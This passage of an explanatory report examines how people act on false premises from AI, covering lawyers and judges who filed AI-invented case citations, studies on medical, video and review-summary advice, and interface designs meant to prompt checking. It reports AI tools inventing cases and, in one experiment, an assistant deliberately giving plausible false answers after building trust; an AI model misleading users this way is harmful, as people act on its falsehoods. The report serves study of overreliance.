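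It is less clear that the lawyers in *Mata* believed what they filed. The judge found bad faith, partly because of their "conscious avoidance" after the court questioned the cases. They may have shown counterfactual bias when they first cited the decisions, but by the time they submitted copies, they had good reason to doubt them. A court filing shows that someone relied on a false premise, but not whether they believed it or were too busy to care if it was true.

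### Real cases with false descriptions

An invented case is the easiest false legal premise to catch. WVXU's *Ohio Supreme Court indefinitely suspends lawyer for citing fake cases* (2026) reports that Arleesha Wilson, an Ohio lawyer, cited four nonexistent cases in a brief against the city of Cleveland. She also cited seven real cases that either lacked the words she quoted or did not support the point she cited them for. Someone who searched only for the names of those seven cases would have found them all and might have stopped there. Catching the errors would have required reading the decisions.

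Misrepresented cases are common among the errors that courts notice. LawDistrict, a company that sells legal documents, sorted 3,609 errors and found that 53% were invented cases, 26% were misrepresented cases and 20% were false quotations, according to Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026). The true share of misrepresented cases is probably higher, because they take longer to detect and undetected errors aren't counted.

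A false legal premise does not always lead to a wrong conclusion. According to The Straits Times, Charlotin told AFP that some lawyers win despite invented citations because they were right on the merits. These lawyers reached a true conclusion from a false premise, as the owner did when she asked only whether she could sue in June 2026.

### Asking another AI to check

Some lawyers did check their work, but with more AI. In a trademark dispute in New York, *Flycatcher v. Affable Avenue*, a defence lawyer cited 60 cases, 14 of which did not exist. Greenberg Traurig's *From Hallucination To Sanctions* (2026) reports that, by his own account, he found cases through an internet search, put his brief through three rounds of AI review and never checked the citations himself.

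If each of the three reviews had independently caught half of the invented cases, there would have been 112 to begin with for 14 to remain, but the brief cited only 60 cases in all. The reviews must have caught far fewer than half, missed the same ones each time, or added invented cases of their own. The lawyer then filed two more documents with false citations while the court was considering what to do about the first. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment, so the lawyer's client lost the case without a trial.

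The Straits Times reports that a lawyer in Louisiana knew his first draft contained errors because a law clerk had found invented quotations in it. He asked Claude, the chatbot that had written the draft, to correct the errors and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven quotations that were either missing from the cited rulings or misrepresented them. Although the lawyer doubted some of the quotations, he trusted the chatbot that had produced them to fix them.

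Court warnings have not always stopped lawyers from citing cases invented by AI. Scientific American's *AI keeps inventing fake cases. Lawyers keep citing them* describes an Alabama lawyer who learned that he had cited a made-up precedent and promised that it would not happen again. According to one of the justices, he cited more nonexistent cases at the end of the next sentence. He almost certainly knew that AI invents cases, but he probably did not connect this with the sentence he was writing, or did not want to spend time checking.

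### Orders that rested on invented material

Some judges have issued orders that contained invented legal premises, even though judges can check premises before acting on them and usually have staff and legal databases to help.

In July 2025 Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law that banned diversity, equity and inclusion programmes in public schools and universities. His order named people who were not parties to the case, quoted words that the law did not contain and relied on declarations from people who did not exist or had never taken part. A law clerk had drafted it with Perplexity, an AI search tool. MyJoyOnline's *US appeals court considers reassigning case from judge over AI use* (2026) reports that the judge later called posting the draft "a lapse in human oversight". He was one of two federal judges who admitted to a Senate inquiry that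 their staff had used AI to prepare faulty orders.

Lawyers for the state asked about the errors within two days, and the judge issued a corrected order. But the new version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, supposedly a 1974 appeal decision. *"Federal Judge's Order" "Lists Incorrect Parties," Includes "Wrong Quotes" and Nonexistent Cases* (2025), a post on the law professors' blog The Volokh Conspiracy, repeated a newspaper's finding that no such case seemed to exist. The judge nevertheless made the corrected order part of a longer-lasting injunction. According to the appeal court's opinion, quoted in Hot Air's *Most Epic Benchslap Ever* (2026), the invented citation came to light in that court only at oral argument, about a year after the newspaper's report.

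The order in which people found the errors fits the research on routine checking. The wrong names and quotations contradicted what the state's lawyers already knew about the parties and the law. A plausible school case from 1974 contradicted nothing they knew, and it remained even after the judge made a correction specifically to remove such errors.

In October 2026 the Fifth Circuit appeals court cancelled the injunction and sent the case to another judge. One of its objections was that Wingate had "merely excised" the false facts without explaining why the order should stand without them. The National Law Review's *LEGAL ANALYSIS SO POOR THAT IT HARDLY DESERVES THE LABEL* (2026) reproduces the passage. Wingate's decision to keep the order might be an example of the continued influence effect, as in the warehouse experiments, where students went on blaming paint and gas cylinders that they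 knew had never been there.

Another explanation is that the false facts did not affect the decision. According to Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026), the district court maintained that the errors were "clerical" and had not affected its core reasoning. If that is true, the false facts were never premises in any important sense, because the judge would have reached the same conclusion without them. The appeal court suspected that the order served a policy agenda, in which case the false facts may also have made little difference. Court records can't settle whether they mattered, because they can't show what the judge would have decided if the draft had been accurate.

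The same problem arose on the lawyers' side in an Oregon case, *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. After the invented cases came to light, somebody deleted them from the filing but left the statements of law that had depended on them. The court called this a cover-up. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, puts the resulting penalties and fees at $110,204.38, the largest sum it found for a US lawyer. Deleting a false citation removes the visible sign of the error but leaves the conclusion. The owner would do the same if she crossed out "six years" in her notes but kept March 2030 in her diary.

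Judges also use chatbots. Dechert describes an Oklahoma state judge who told an investigator that he had researched an order with ChatGPT and that it cited two cases that do not exist.

People can act on a false premise from a language model without using the model themselves. *Responsible AI in criminal justice* (Calder, Oswald and colleagues, 2026) examines 15 police tasks that a language model might take over in England and Wales. In one hypothetical example, a model adds content to a witness statement, which makes a weak case look stronger and leads to a charge. If the defence noticed the addition, a reliable witness might look unreliable and a strong case might collapse. The witness or a recording of the interview could expose the addition, but the person who decides on the charge sees only an ordinary statement. The paper has no data on how often such errors happen.

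### Why the number of court cases is not a rate

Charlotin's database contained 1,455 decisions on 17 May 2026. Vaquill counted 2,184 in the 10 October version, 1,492 of them from the United States. People without a lawyer accounted for 885 of the US entries. Entries involving a US lawyer rose from 4 in 2023 and 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

Growth may have stopped since then. Around May 2026, Charlotin told Scientific American that the number of decisions per quarter, whose growth had recently looked exponential, had levelled off at 350 to 400. According to a legal scholar's research reported in Keckley (2026), *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations*, the number of cases worldwide fell in both the second and third quarters of the year.

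These reports seem to conflict with the database itself, which gained 729 entries between May and October, or about 450 a quarter. But the total also rises when someone adds an old decision. The Straits Times describes the database as crowd-sourced, so a decision from March might not appear until August. This delay may make the most recent quarter seem to have fewer decisions than it did. Comparing years can also show a steep rise even if each new quarter is slightly lower than the last. Legal Reader gives 574 US cases for the first half of 2026, already more than the 526 for all of 2025.

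Even a perfect count would not show how often lawyers accept false premises. The number of recorded cases is roughly

filings written with AI × share with an uncorrected falsehood × share that a court notices and writes about

The same number of database entries can result from very different error rates. Suppose US lawyers filed 36,000 documents written with AI. If 2% contained an uncorrected falsehood and courts recorded half of those, the database would gain 360 entries. It would also gain 360 if the error rate were five times as high, at 10%, and courts recorded only one in ten of the falsehoods.

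A falling count is just as ambiguous. Lawyers may have started to check, or models may be inventing fewer cases. But judges may also have grown tired of writing about the problem, or the remaining errors may be misdescriptions, which are harder to find.

The database leaves out people whose errors nobody caught. It also leaves out people who used AI without harm, either because the answer was right or because they found the invented case and deleted it before filing. It therefore can't show how common it is for lawyers to check every citation. When the database held 719 cases, Social Science Space noted that this was a tiny share of US litigation and that courts had probably missed others.

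Entries also vary in what they establish. Charlotin includes decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material and, as an exception, some in which the use of AI was only alleged. An entry may record a warning but no penalty. Of the 587 US entries that involve a lawyer, Vaquill counted 116 with a professional sanction. Most of the 587 don't identify the AI tool, so they can't show which products are the most dangerous.

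The large US share doesn't mean that American lawyers are especially careless. US court records are relatively accessible, according to Thomson Reuters' *Responsible AI use for courts* (2026), which comes from a company that sells AI tools to lawyers. Courts are also unusually open compared with other workplaces. The opposing lawyer in *Mata* had a strong reason to look for errors in the filings, but most books and business reports have no such reader. Scientific American mentions the author of a book on AI and truth who admitted that it contained more than half a dozen invented or misattributed quotations.

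The court record shows that the failure happens among trained professionals whose reputations are at stake, in a field where checking is often quick. To learn how often it happens, researchers would need to check every citation in a random sample of filings, including those nobody challenged.

### Patients who did worse than the model

Medicine offers a large experiment, but it mostly concerns a problem other than accepting false premises. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean and colleagues asked 1,298 people without medical training to identify the medical problem in written scenarios and decide what kind of care to seek, some with help from a language model. The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when given the scenarios directly, but people using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5%.

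Blanchard and colleagues, whose review includes the trial, add that people with a model did no better than people who used their usual resources. They suggest that the gap can come from the interaction as well as from errors in the model.

Such a gap could arise because a user describes the scenario badly, for example by leaving out the stiff neck that distinguishes a dangerous headache from an ordinary one, and gets a worse answer than the model gave on its own. It could also arise because the model names the right condition but the user overlooks it, misunderstands it or prefers another. Neither explanation requires anyone to accept a false premise, and in the second the user fails to accept a true statement.

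Excessive trust in the models can't be the main explanation for this result. If the models had been as accurate in conversation as they were alone, and users had copied every answer, the users would have scored about 95%, nearly triple their actual score. They scored 60 percentage points lower because the right information did not get from the scenario to the model, or from the model to their final answer.

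Some users may still have accepted false statements from the models. The researchers did not plant any errors, so the errors were the models' own and varied between conversations. The trial measured the user's final choice of condition and care. To find counterfactual bias, someone would have to mark each false statement in the conversations and check whether the user's decision depended on it.

Doctors might resist errors that patients miss, since they can recognise an implausible diagnosis. A randomised trial can test this by giving some doctors deliberately wrong advice and comparing them with doctors who get correct advice or none. Such a trial tests how doctors respond to wrong answers, which they can check against the patient's symptoms, but not how they respond to false premises. An AI-written summary of a patient's record might contain a false premise, such as "As she has no allergy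 to penicillin, amoxicillin is suitable." Medical knowledge doesn't help a doctor catch this error, because the drug would be a sensible choice if the premise were true. Only the original record or the patient can show that it is false. Kıyak and colleagues tested a warning on medical students and measured whether they followed diagnostic advice, so their study also concerned answers.

An experiment described in Scientific American suggests that people may not be more careful when lives depend on a decision. Alan Wagner, Colin Holbrook and colleagues asked people to classify images as showing civilians or enemy fighters and to decide whether to fire a missile. A robot then randomly agreed or disagreed with each classification. Participants' first judgements were mostly accurate, but they reversed most of those the robot disagreed with. The researchers had shown them images of civilian victims,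 including children, and Holbrook says the participants took the task seriously.

This experiment tested wrong answers, and the missile was not real. Participants had no second source to consult, so the experiment can't show whether high stakes make people check one. The results suggest that caring about the outcome is not enough by itself. People who care a great deal may even defer more readily to a machine if they think it has more information than they do.

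### False answers about short videos

*Overreliance on AI in Information-seeking from Video Content* (Møller, Pierri and colleagues, 2026) tested 917 people in the US and UK with three rounds of three questions about the 2025 Louvre robbery, the history of the Olympic Games and the loss of the *Titan* submersible. Each answer was in one of three YouTube videos on the page, so participants could check it on the same screen. Some participants had only the videos, while others could also ask an assistant based on Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

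For one group, the assistant was honest for two rounds and then, without warning, gave plausible false answers in the third. More than 90% of its answers in that round were wrong. The researchers recorded whether each participant had watched the part of the video that contained the answer, defined as seeing more than half of that part.

The table gives the approximate share of correct answers for the longer videos, which lasted one to five minutes. Some figures are calculated from the differences that Møller and colleagues report.

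| Assistant | Watched the relevant part | Did not watch it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86% | 50% |
| Honest | 93% | 85% |
| False answers | 81% | 17% |

In the last row, 60% of the answers came from participants who did not watch the relevant part. If we weight the two columns accordingly, people with the deceptive assistant answered roughly 43% of the questions correctly.

With the short videos, a complete check took less than a minute, but participants with the deceptive assistant still answered 45% of the questions without watching the relevant part. Only about 20% of those answers were correct. The burden of checking can't have been the main obstacle here, at least not in the way a $50 call to a lawyer might be. But a wrong answer about the Louvre did participants very little harm, so the loss in the checking rule was also small.

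Participants also had good reason to check the assistant less, because it had been right for two rounds. As the rounds went on, more people asked it directly and fewer watched the videos. Watching the relevant part was associated with a gain of only about 8 percentage points with an honest assistant, but about 64 points with the deceptive one. Participants weren't told which assistant they had, so they couldn't know which gain to expect. Møller and colleagues stress that the result reflects trust built up by earlier good answers, not the effect of a deceptive assistant in general.

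The difference between the columns may not be due to watching alone. The researchers assigned the assistants at random, but participants chose whether to watch, and those who did may have been more careful people who would have done better anyway. The comparison down each column has a milder form of the same problem, because the assistant affected who chose to watch.

A minority did become suspicious. For short videos, people asked the assistant and then watched the relevant part in 7.9% of cases when its answers were honest and 15.7% when they were false. For long videos, the share rose from 9.9% to 13.8%. Something about the false answers, perhaps their implausibility, must have prompted the extra checks. People with the deceptive assistant also lost some or all of the time that an honest one would have saved them.

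Participants rated their confidence at about 4.5 out of 5 on average, whether they had no assistant, an honest one or a deceptive one. People who hadn't watched the relevant part were slightly less confident, but the difference did not reflect how much worse their answers were. Participants' confidence was therefore almost no guide to whether the assistant had misled them.

In the video experiment, participants asked for a fact, received a false one and typed it into a box. They didn't go on to make decisions based on it, as the owner does. Spatharioti and colleagues came closer to studying such decisions in an experiment on choosing cars, in which people relied too much on a search assistant's incorrect product information.

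### Summaries that turned a review around

Shoppers often read a summary of reviews instead of the reviews themselves. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (Alessa, Somane and colleagues, 2025) found that language models changed the sentiment of the text they summarised in 26.42% of cases. The models were mostly small, and the only commercial one was GPT-3.5, so current assistants may do this less.

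To test the effect on readers, 70 people were given either original reviews or AI-generated summaries of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios. Readers of the summaries said they would buy the product in 84% of cases, compared with 52% for readers of the originals. The paper's abstract and UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* both describe this as "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, which means readers of the summaries were about 62% more likely to say they would buy.

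The gap also applies only to unusual summaries. UC San Diego explains that the researchers chose examples with extreme changes, such as a negative review that became positive. If the 26% of summaries with changed sentiment all had the full 32-point effect and the rest had none, the average effect over all summaries would be about 8 points. The actual average is probably smaller, because most changes are milder and some make a good review sound worse.

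These readers may not have accepted a false premise. A summary can reverse the impression a review gives without stating anything false. If a customer writes that a radio sounds excellent but stopped working after a week, the summary "the reviewer praises the sound" is true. A reader might wrongly infer that the customer was satisfied and buy the radio on that basis, but she would have supplied the false premise herself. Other summaries may have stated outright that a reviewer recommended a product she had criticised. The experiment did not separate these two cases.

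Readers of a summary couldn't see the original review, which would have let them discover the change. On a shopping site they could open it in a click or two, though few people would do so for a headlamp. The study measured what people said they would buy, not actual purchases.

### A refund that the rules did not allow

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer spent money relying on a false account of the refund rules from the airline's chatbot. When the airline refused the refund, he took it to a Canadian tribunal. As Blanchard and colleagues recount, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this argument and held the airline responsible for the misleading information.

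The customer could have checked the correct rules on the airline's website, but he would have needed a reason to trust one part of the site over another. Because the airline had written the rules that its chatbot misstated, a traveller would have little reason to doubt the chatbot's answer. The owner's assistant had no such authority over limitation periods. This makes the customer's mistake more reasonable than the owner's, and it may explain why the tribunal held the airline responsible.

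The case also shows how a wrong answer becomes a false premise. The chatbot answered the customer's question about refunds incorrectly, and he used that answer to decide what to do with his money. An experiment that stopped at the answer would have recorded the error but missed the decision he based on it.

The case shares the court database's weakness as evidence of how people generally behave. It describes one customer who was misled and complained. Other customers may have received the same answer but found the correct page, or lost money and did not complain.

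### How directly the evidence tests premise acceptance

The most direct evidence would show a person drawing a conclusion from a statement known to be false, with some sign that the person took the statement as true. By that standard, the evidence from these settings ranks as follows.

| Rank | Evidence | What was false | Who could have checked | What the evidence records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Moffatt v. Air Canada* | The refund rules | The customer, elsewhere on the airline's website | One person's decision and loss |
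| 2 | Court filings and orders | The existence or content of earlier decisions, and sometimes the facts of the case | Lawyers, clerks and judges, in legal databases and case files | Errors that a court noticed |
| 3 | Møller and colleagues | Direct answers about videos | Participants, by watching the video | Accuracy and confidence |
| 4 | Alessa and colleagues | The tone of a review, and perhaps some facts | A shopper, by opening the review | Stated intention to buy |
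| 5 | Bean and colleagues | Nothing that the researchers planted | Participants, with other sources | Choice of condition and care |

The airline customer's case is stronger evidence of belief than the lawyers' cases because he had nothing to gain by pretending to believe the chatbot. A lawyer might file a citation she half suspects is false, hoping nobody looks it up. Court cases in which a lawyer admitted that he had thought the text was accurate, as in Louisiana, are more direct evidence than *Mata*, where the judge found that the lawyers had avoided learning the truth.

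Ranking the evidence by how well it measures the size of an effect would give a very different order. The video experiment would come first because it had a large sample and random assignment, and the single refund dispute would come last. Bean and colleagues' trial would also rank high, although it mostly measures a different effect. In the settings where people most clearly acted on a false premise, nobody counted how many people didn't.

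## Interface designs that prompt checking

Chatbot designers can change what the owner sees around the six-year figure, even if they can't stop the model from getting it wrong. They could link to the statute beside the figure, colour the figure red, or ask for her own estimate before showing the answer. Any of these might make her check the figure, but it might also make her reject correct advice. A fair test therefore has to count both how often users accept wrong advice and how often they reject correct advice.

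### Measuring reliance on right and wrong advice

In 2023, Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures that do this. A participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) reproduces the formulas, which in words are:

relative AI reliance = switches to the right answer ÷ cases where the first answer was wrong and the advice was right

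relative self-reliance = right answers kept ÷ cases where the first answer was right and the advice was wrong

Higher is better for both measures. If people keep a correct answer 40% of the time when given wrong advice, their relative self-reliance is 40%, and they overrely on the advice in the other 60% of cases.

In a hypothetical example, a company adds a feature that urges users to reconsider advice before accepting it. The table shows how many cases ended with the right answer.

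| Type of case | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong at first, right advice | 30 of 40 (75%) | 22 of 40 (55%) |
| Right at first, wrong advice | 8 of 20 (40%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Both types together | 38 of 60 | 34 of 60 |

Overreliance fell from 60% to 40%, but people ended up with fewer right answers because the feature led eight people to reject right advice and only four to reject wrong advice. If a study reported only overreliance, the feature would look successful.

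The feature could still be worth having if accepting wrong advice does more than twice as much harm as rejecting right advice. For the owner the ratio is far higher, because she could lose a $10,000 claim by accepting a wrong limitation period but would waste only $50 on a call to a lawyer by doubting a correct one. For someone who wants to know which of two films is longer, the two mistakes are about equally bad, so the feature does more harm than good.

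Designs can also make people rely more on AI advice, including wrong advice. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people took right advice more often when the explanation included examples than when it only listed the features behind the AI's prediction. But they also gave up a right answer for wrong advice more often than people who got no examples. Both results had wide margins of error.

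Neither measure would count the owner as a success if she called a lawyer and learned that the period is three years, although a good design should prompt that call. She started without a figure and received a wrong one, so she had no right answer to keep and no right advice to take. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of reliance measures, includes another scheme that classes this outcome as appropriate reliance. The review also notes that there is little research on whether the measures are valid across fields.

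Both measures also score answers, not premises. A researcher could adapt them by asking participants, before and after they read the advice, how long the limitation period is. But this question would draw attention to the premise that people tend to overlook.

### Links to sources

A link beside a claim should make checking easier, because the reader doesn't have to search for a source. Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, first watched 16 people answer questions with ChatGPT while thinking aloud. One question was how many grains of rice would lie on the last square of a Go board if the first square held one grain and each later square held double the number before it. ChatGPT got the size of the board wrong. The participant accepted its answer at first, then checked the sources, noticed the error and gave the right number.

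This was a false premise in the strict sense, since redoing the multiplication would not have exposed it, but it was only one case. Across the study, participants 11 times reached a right answer after ChatGPT gave a wrong one, and they had checked sources in seven of those cases. They still agreed with a wrong answer in four of the 30 cases where they checked.

Kim and colleagues then ran an experiment with 308 people and a fictional AI called Theta. Each participant answered eight yes-or-no or either-or questions about little-known facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. Theta was right half the time. Its answers came with an explanation, three links, both or neither. Participants could open the links but not search for themselves. The experiment scored only the answers, although the explanations for wrong answers often contained false statements too.

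| What came with the answer | Correct when Theta was right | Correct when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Links | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made people follow Theta more often whether or not it was right. Links helped in both columns, which is rare among the designs tested. Blanchard and colleagues suggest that the two differ because a link makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation may make it feel complete without making it easier to judge.

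A company that wants the most correct answers overall still has a reason to include explanations, even though they make a chatbot's wrong answers more convincing. Links alone led to the most correct answers when Theta was right half the time. If people reacted the same way to a more accurate AI, links with an explanation would do better once the AI was right more than about 57% of the time. Most chatbots that people use for facts are probably above that level.

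Links can also reassure people who never open them. When Theta was wrong and gave no explanation, adding links raised participants' average confidence from 4.9 to 5.4 on a seven-point scale and lowered the share who wanted to ask a follow-up question from 65% to 47%. Participants opened a link in only 28% of these cases, and 189 of the 308 never opened one. Some said an answer seemed more credible simply because it had links.

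When Theta was wrong, people who opened at least one link answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but opened none. The links may not account for the whole gap, because the people who opened them may also have been more careful in general. Most answers given after opening a link were still wrong, although the linked pages were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

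Real links are often worse than these. A link to the current statute would help the owner if she found the right section and understood it, but a link to the outdated web page where the assistant got its figure would only reinforce her mistake.

### Contradictions within an answer

Readers can notice a contradiction in an explanation without opening any sources. Kim and colleagues had not planned to include contradictions, but three of Theta's twelve wrong explanations contained one. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but also gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half.

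Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers that contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations were consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so the three questions with self-contradictory answers may have been easier to doubt for some other reason.

In their first study, contradictions had a more useful effect. One participant saw ChatGPT give 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, spent three more rounds checking individual facts, and arrived at the right answer. The contradiction showed which fact needed checking, whereas general doubt would not have.

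A false premise may not produce a contradiction, because a model can use the same wrong figure throughout. The assistant's "six years" is consistent with its date of March 2030. A designer could have the interface ask the model the same question several times and show the owner where the replies differ. If some gave six years and others three, she would know that at least one was wrong. But if the model had learned six years from many outdated pages, all the replies might agree, and she would trust the wrong figure more.

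### Colouring doubtful figures

Highlighting shows readers which claim to check. The experiments in *Effects of LLM-based Search on Decision Making* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2025) are among the closest to a real test of false premises. Participants imagined that they ran a delivery service and had to choose between two cars. The better car had more cargo space relative to its length, so a wrong figure for cargo space leads to a wrong ratio and then to the wrong choice.

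In the first experiment, which had no highlighting, some of the 90 participants used a traditional search engine and others used an assistant based on GPT-3.5. The last of the five choices involved a Toyota 4Runner, and the assistant tended to give its cargo space with the back seats up instead of folded down. On that choice, 93% of people with the search engine chose correctly, compared with 47% of those with the assistant.

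Participants' choices depended greatly on what they asked the assistant. Of the 51 people who had the assistant, 30 sent a single query, and 23 of those 30 got a wrong reply and chose the wrong car. Most of the 23 had pasted in the whole question. The 11 people who sent four or more queries all received accurate replies and chose correctly. Nobody who received a wrong reply asked about that car or measurement again.

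The pasted questions also make the result harder to interpret. Participants who asked for each measurement and worked out the ratio themselves would be reasoning from a false premise if a measurement was wrong. But those who pasted the whole question received a conclusion along with the figures, and may have ignored the figures. Spatharioti and colleagues scored only the final choice, which doesn't distinguish the two cases.

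In the second experiment, 120 people used an assistant based on GPT-3, an older model that reported a probability for each piece of its output. One group saw plain text. Another saw measurements in red if the model had given them a probability of 50% or less. A third also saw the more probable measurements in green. On the choice where the assistant was likely to be wrong, 26% of the plain-text group chose correctly, compared with 53% of the group with red only and 58% of the group with both colours.

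The colour highlighting worked by prompting extra follow-up queries, mostly on the third task. Among people who began with a full comparison of the two cars, 5 of 24 with highlighting sent a meaningful follow-up query on the second task, when the first reply was usually right, and 15 of 31 did on the third, when it was often wrong. Without highlighting, 2 of 19 did so on either task.

The experiment made that checking unusually effective. To control when errors appeared, Spatharioti and colleagues gave the model the true measurements for every query except the first in the third task, so a participant who asked the same assistant again would usually get the right figure. An ordinary chatbot that was wrong the first time could easily repeat the mistake. The result is good evidence that people will recheck a figure shown in red, but not that they will check it against a reliable source.

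Colour-coding also depends on the model assigning low probabilities to its errors. A model trained on many web pages containing "six years" may assign that figure a high probability, and the owner would then see it in green or without any colour. Spatharioti and colleagues point out that these probabilities need not match how often a figure is correct. They also had to use GPT-3 because the newer GPT-3.5 did not report probabilities at the time.

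### Making the user think first

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested cognitive forcing functions, which are meant to make people think about a problem before they settle on an AI's suggestion. Participants made decisions about nutrition with suggestions from an AI. Some had to decide for themselves before they saw the suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some could choose whether and when to see it.

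In one experiment, interface designs that prompt checking reduced overreliance on AI more than explanations did, but participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced it most. The designs mainly helped people who enjoy demanding mental work, who may need the help least. The experiment tested wrong suggestions rather than false premises, and it predates today's chatbots.

Ashktorab, Desmond and colleagues (2024) tried similar designs with generated text in *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation*. They asked 34 employees of a large company to answer questions about its staff policies, such as leave and health insurance. Participants saw the relevant policy document and an AI-written reply, which they could use, edit or discard. Half of the replies did not match the document. The documents were genuine, so participants could check the replies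 against them.

Each participant got one of three designs, which appeared in half of their eight tasks:

- Under "Formulate", they wrote their own reply before they saw the AI's.
- Under "Read First", they saw the document before the rest of the task.
- Under "Highlight", colour marked the sentences in the document that were most similar to the AI's reply.

People used material from the AI in about 92% of the tasks with a good reply and 13% of those with a false one. They were good at spotting false replies, probably because they had the correct information in front of them and were told to compare the reply with it. The false replies they missed still lowered the quality of their work, and none of the three designs measurably reduced that loss of quality.

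The designs may still be useful, because the study could detect only a very large improvement. The 34 participants faced 136 false replies in all and used about 18 of them, and those few errors were divided among three designs and two versions of each task. People who face false claims without a document to consult may benefit more from a forcing function, or they may lack the information they need to judge the claims.

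In the study by Ashktorab and colleagues, one participant under "Formulate" first wrote, honestly, that they did not have the information. After reading the AI's false reply, the same person abandoned that answer and told the customer to sign up for benefits with a new employer or risk losing some. AI advice similarly displaced "I don't know" answers to the film questions that Marcoccia and colleagues used.

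Others kept a correct reply and added the AI's false one to it. The policy required employees to pay for personal hotel stays with their own credit card. One final reply first repeated the AI's claim that the customer could use the company card, then said to book with a personal card. The usual measures of reliance don't account for someone who both accepts and rejects the same advice.

"Formulate" may also have led people to rely more on the AI in tasks where they did not have to write first. In those tasks, they used the AI's text 61% of the time, compared with 42% in the "Highlight" group. Ashktorab and colleagues suggest that people were compensating for the extra effort they made when they had to write first. The difference could be due to chance, but a company that makes its users think on some questions should check whether they think less on the others.

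Suppose the assistant had asked the owner to estimate her filing deadline before it answered. She would have guessed or written that she had no idea. This might have reminded her that she could not judge the reply, but she would still have needed a source for the limitation period. Forcing functions like this one are better suited to mistakes that a person can find by thinking, such as a miscalculated date.

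### Three designs on the same questions

Researchers usually test each design on its own task, which makes the results hard to compare. Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, gave 400 people the same questions and varied only the advice. Participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, and estimated how many chickpeas or jellybeans were in two jars. They first answered alone, then saw advice from GPT-4o and answered again.

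One group saw the advice unchanged. A second saw it with an added sentence reminding them to verify it. A third saw it with words in red or pink where the model's confidence in its wording was lower. The fourth saw an "implicit answer", which gave the reasoning for an answer or the steps of a calculation but left out the result.

The first two columns of the table show the results for the logic questions. They are close to the measures of Schemmer and colleagues, except that "resisted wrong advice" also includes people who kept one wrong answer instead of switching to another. The last two columns, calculated from the first two, show how often people would choose correctly between their own answer and the AI's if the advice were right in 50% or 90% of such cases.

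| Design | Followed right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Right choices, half of advice right | Right choices, 90% of advice right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 66% | 44% | 55% | 64% |
| Reminder | 71% | 56% | 64% | 70% |
| Highlighting | 52% | 62% | 57% | 53% |
| Implicit answer | 58% | 63% | 61% | 59% |

Highlighting and implicit answers both made people better at resisting wrong advice. Both also seemed to make people less likely to follow right advice, though those drops could be due to chance. If the drops are real, both designs help slightly when the AI is wrong half the time and do harm when it is usually right. Researchers tend to test AI that is wrong about half the time because they need plenty of errors to study, but most people use chatbots that are right more often.

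Bo and colleagues summarise each design by dividing how often people follow right advice by how often they follow wrong advice. The reminder raised this ratio from 1.17 to 1.62 and was the only design with a statistically reliable improvement. However, a design can make people more discerning by this measure and still lead them to fewer right answers. In the invented example with 60 cases, the ratio rises from 1.25 to about 1.38 while the number of right answers falls from 38 to 34.

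The simple reminder did surprisingly well here, given that general warnings have a mixed record elsewhere. It did not have the same advantage on the jar task, where no design reliably improved the ratio. Implicit answers had the clearest effect on that task. If any move towards the AI's number counts as reliance, they raised resistance to unhelpful advice from 15% to 43% but cut the use of helpful advice from 91% to 67%. Participants had to finish the calculation themselves to get the AI's estimate, and many seem to have decided it wasn't worth the effort.

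Highlighting may have had a weaker effect in Bo and colleagues' study than in the experiment on cars because the two studies highlighted different things. In the car experiment, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured only measurements, whereas Bo and colleagues coloured any word that the model had been unsure of. A model can be unsure of a word because several others would have worked as well, and colouring a word such as "therefore" gives the reader nothing to check. The participants choosing cars could also send another query about a highlighted figure, but Bo and colleagues asked theirs not to use other sources.

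The study offers little direct evidence about false premises. Bo and colleagues wanted problems that an ordinary person could solve by reasoning, so they deliberately left out factual questions and would have excluded the owner's problem. Their finding on confidence may still apply to her. On the logic questions, people's confidence rose more after they made the wrong choice about the advice than after they made the right one, so feeling surer after reading an answer is a poor sign that the answer is right.

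### Counterarguments, questions and lists of assumptions

A chatbot could also challenge its own answers. Beneath the date of March 2030, it might add, "This would be wrong if a shorter limitation period applies to your contract." *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides, 2026) describes a spreadsheet tool by Sarkar and others that follows each suggestion with a short "provocation", which points out a possible problem or an alternative.

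Another design uses contrastive explanations, which compare the AI's choice with the one a person would probably have made. If many people assume they have six years to sue, the explanation could include that assumption and the reason the period is three. This helps only when the model is right and the user is wrong. If the model has made the same mistake, there is no contrast to explain.

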